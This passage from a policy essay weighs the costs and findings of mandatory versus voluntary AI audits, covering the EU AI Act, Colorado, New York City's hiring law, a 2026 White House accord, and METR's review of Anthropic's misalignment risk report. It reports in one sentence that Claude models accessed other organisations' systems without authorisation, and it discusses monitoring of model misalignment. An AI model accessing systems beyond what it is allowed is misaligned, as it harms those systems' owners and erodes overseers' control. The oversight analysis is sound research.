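Advocates answer the cost objection mainly by proposing to limit mandatory audits to high-risk uses, so that a vendor would have to audit a hiring program but not a spelling checker. Goodman reports wide support among commenters for matching the requirements to the risk. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another group of commenters called the costs modest compared with the total cost of developing a system. The NTIA suggested that different industries could share standards, that auditors could build on companies' internal reviews, and that the government or trade associations could help firms comply, but it did not estimate how much these measures would save.

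Thierer could answer that "high-risk" is a large category, since hiring, lending, housing, education and health care make up a large part of the economy. A start-up whose only product is a hiring program would still have to be audited. Legislators could exempt small firms, but a small vendor's program can reject as many applicants as a big vendor's if it has one large customer. There were also few qualified auditors. Goodman acknowledges that strict rules on auditors' independence could shrink the supply and raise prices, at least in the short term.

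Some advocates deny that oversight slows companies down. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI auditor, told a House committee in 2023 that "brakes help you drive faster", because drivers who can stop feel safe at higher speeds. Thierer accepts that audits can build trust in a product. Chowdhury's comparison supports audits, but it does not show that mandatory audits build more trust than voluntary ones, or enough to justify their cost.

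### Critics who fit neither camp

In a 2023 framework that Goodman quotes, the AI Now Institute, EPIC and the campaign group Accountable Tech argued that schemes built mainly on auditing "further empower industry leaders, overburden small businesses" and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. Much of this is consistent with Thierer's views, but he distrusts audits as a route to regulation, while the three groups distrust them as a substitute for it. The groups want companies to prove that their products are not harmful, which is the precautionary rule he most opposes.

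Neel Guha and co-authors (2024), including Raji, warn that popular proposals for regulating AI often do not match the harms that prompted them. If applicants suffer mainly because employers never explain rejections, a duty to give reasons would help them more than a bias audit. Rules can also conflict. An auditor testing for racial bias needs to know applicants' race, but a privacy rule may discourage the employer from recording it. They ask lawmakers to identify the harm and check that an agency has the skills to enforce a rule before choosing it. These concerns count against broad audit mandates, but they do not justify leaving the harm unaddressed.

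Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, wants people to compare algorithms with the human decisions they replace. Suppose the retailer's managers, reading applications themselves, passed women at 60 percent of the men's rate. The program's 70 percent would then be an improvement, but an audit of the program alone would still flag it. If the law requires audits only of software, the retailer may go back to the managers, whose decisions nobody measures. Advocates can reply that a popular program repeats the same mistake at hundreds of employers, while a biased manager affects only one. They could also adopt Ball's test, since an assessor can include the human comparison.

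Ball also opposes impact assessments for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A hiring program has a single use, so its vendor can list the people it might harm, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything that millions of users will do with it. Goodman accepts that this makes such models harder to evaluate. Some commenters asked the NTIA for a narrower duty instead. Anthropic, for example, recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers can look for a particular dangerous ability without predicting every use of the model.

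## What required and voluntary audits have cost and found

In his 2023 filing to the NTIA, Thierer wrote that the EU AI Act would cost "roughly $193,000-$330,000 upfront plus $71,400 in yearly maintenance costs". He attributed the estimate to the European Commission.

### The price of the EU AI Act

The figures come from a 2021 study that Andrea Renda and colleagues wrote for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. The study gives them in euros, but Thierer reported the same numbers in dollars. At the April 2021 exchange rate of about $1.20 to the euro, the range would be roughly $232,000 to $396,000, plus $86,000 a year, so he understated the cost.

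He also interprets the sum more broadly than the study does. It is the cost of setting up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing and testing a product, managing its data and handling problems after the sale. The estimate applies to a company that builds a high-risk system and has no such procedures. A medical device maker usually has them and would only need to extend them. In the hiring example, the vendor would pay this cost, not the retailer.

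The Commission expected the rest of the work to cost much less. In the memorandum accompanying its 2021 proposal, it estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would add another €3,000 to €7,500.

Suppose the vendor has revenue of €1 million a year, sells only the hiring program and has no quality management system. Over five years it would pay the set-up cost once, the maintenance cost four times and the cost of the program's own compliance once:

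| Five-year cost to the vendor | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €193,000 | €330,000 |
| Four years of maintenance | €285,600 | €285,600 |
| Compliance and checks for one program | €9,000 | €14,500 |
| Total | €487,600 | €630,100 |

That is 10 to 13 percent of the vendor's revenue. A competitor with €20 million in revenue would pay about 0.5 percent of its revenue for the same work, so Thierer is right that a fixed cost like this favours large companies. But the example depends on the assumption that a small vendor needs a system as elaborate as the one priced in the study. The final Act requires the system to be proportionate to the company's size and lets the smallest companies meet some requirements in a simplified way.

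These are forecasts from 2021, based on a draft law, and the EU has postponed the duties that would test them. The rules for uses such as hiring and lending were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for those uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. Thierer warned in 2023 that the field was too immature for mandates, and the late standards support him on the timing.

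Colorado retreated further. Its 2024 AI Act would have required employers, lenders and other users of high-risk systems to complete yearly impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but worried publicly about its effect on innovation. Businesses complained that the duties were vague and expensive. Legislators met in August 2025 to amend the law, failed to agree on changes and instead delayed its start from February to June 2026. President Trump criticised the law by name in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

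In May 2026 Colorado replaced the Act with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments and relies instead on telling people that an automated system is involved and explaining decisions that go against them, which is close to the remedy Guha and co-authors suggested for rejected applicants. Colorado abandoned its assessments before any company had to complete one, so the episode is evidence of how much businesses feared the cost but doesn't show what it would have been.

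### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

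The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Black women. For the retailer's program, the summary would show that women pass at 70 percent of the men's rate. The retailer could keep using the program, because the law sets no passing score. City officials therefore don't have to decide what counts as fair, which avoids one of Thierer's main objections. The published figure could still help a rejected applicant sue under ordinary discrimination law.

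Fewer than 5 percent of the employers studied in *Null Compliance* (2024) had posted an audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting that number. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or counts for more than any other factor in the decision, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test. When an employer has posted no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, using a tool that falls outside the definition, or using no tool at all. If the retailer's managers say that they treat the program's score as one factor among several, the retailer may not be required to have an audit.

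For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define the tools it covered or what made an auditor independent. Auditors, vendors and employers had to settle those questions among themselves.

The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department waited for complaints, and received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found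 at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Thierer could fairly cite New York as a mandate that created legal duties and produced little useful information. But he expected mandates to bury companies in paperwork and give opponents a way to stop products, and this one was easy to ignore. The fines are modest, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a month without an audit could cost up to $44,000. An employer that thinks it will never be caught has little reason to worry about either amount.

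The drafting and enforcement of New York's law are mostly to blame. Legislators could define the covered tools more broadly, require employers to state whether they use one, and tell the department to inspect companies without waiting for complaints. Each change would also raise compliance costs, and a stricter law might have run into more of the problems Thierer describes.

New York gave applicants a place to complain but received only two complaints. This is also a problem for Thierer's alternative, because the agencies and courts he relies on usually act only after someone complains.

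The posted audits are also weak evidence about bias in hiring software generally. Employers have an obvious reason not to post bad results, so the 18 reports are probably not typical. Neither *Null Compliance* nor the Comptroller's review measured whether employers changed their tools after an audit, which is the effect advocates most need to demonstrate.

### The White House Accord

Large AI developers are about to try something closer to Thierer's programme. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation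 for the major developers.

The two-page accord describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company first monitors whether its models behave as intended and what they can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

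The September text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they may start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist.

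The accord also does not define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with reviews of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the most serious risks. Customers could then mistake a narrow favourable report for approval of the whole system, which is the audit-washing that Goodman and Tréhu warned about.

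Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment, and stricter qualifications would benefit an established firm like hers. Another professional auditor made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects the public and shields careful auditors from cheaper rivals. Their commercial interest is reason for caution about the rules they propose, but anyone can confirm the gap they describe by reading the accord. Desai shares one of Thierer's worries, since she wants standards that smaller developers can afford.

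Critics with no financial stake have made the same complaint. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under President Obama, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), calls the framework a positive step in many ways, but he too thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

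The accord has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that publicly promised an outside audit and never commissioned one might face an FTC case for deceiving consumers, which is the kind of backstop Thierer has in mind. A case against a company that hired a lenient auditor would be harder to bring, because companies did not promise strict audits in the accord. Companies can also stay out. Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch that day, but Amazon is not among the six.

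### The Senate bill blocked the same day

While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report any safety or security incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

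Warner's bill was much closer to what Thierer fears than either of the 2022 bills, neither of which made a company wait for the FTC. It would have made developers wait more than six weeks, during which a board with enforceable standards could press for changes. But it covered only frontier developers, so it would not have applied to a small vendor of hiring software.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to address the growing number of state AI laws. His first objection resembles Thierer's concern about officials' discretion, but Cruz did not oppose all AI legislation. He said he was working with Senators Thune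 and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic AI risks.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies approaching enormous stock market listings would put safety ahead of their share price. Mandatory testing also had a Republican supporter in Josh Hawley of Missouri, who called in *The Washington Post* the same day for compulsory national security tests before models are released. The procedure does not show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Warner intends to keep pushing it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

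### METR's review of Anthropic

The accord's auditors have not reported yet, but an earlier review gives some idea of what a capable outsider can do without a mandate. On 20 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend).

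METR's best guess in that review was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The main reason for reassurance weakens as later models become more capable.

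The public version of the review leaves out some of the evidence, including examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR published that conclusion, but outsiders cannot check it against the examples.

Thierer could cite the review as an example of an outside evaluator sharply criticising a company without a legal mandate. Advocates of mandates can answer that another company could refuse to show an evaluator its unpublished evidence. The accord calls for an auditor to assess whether a company's controls work, but it does not guarantee the auditor access to unpublished evidence or require the company to publish an unfavourable report.
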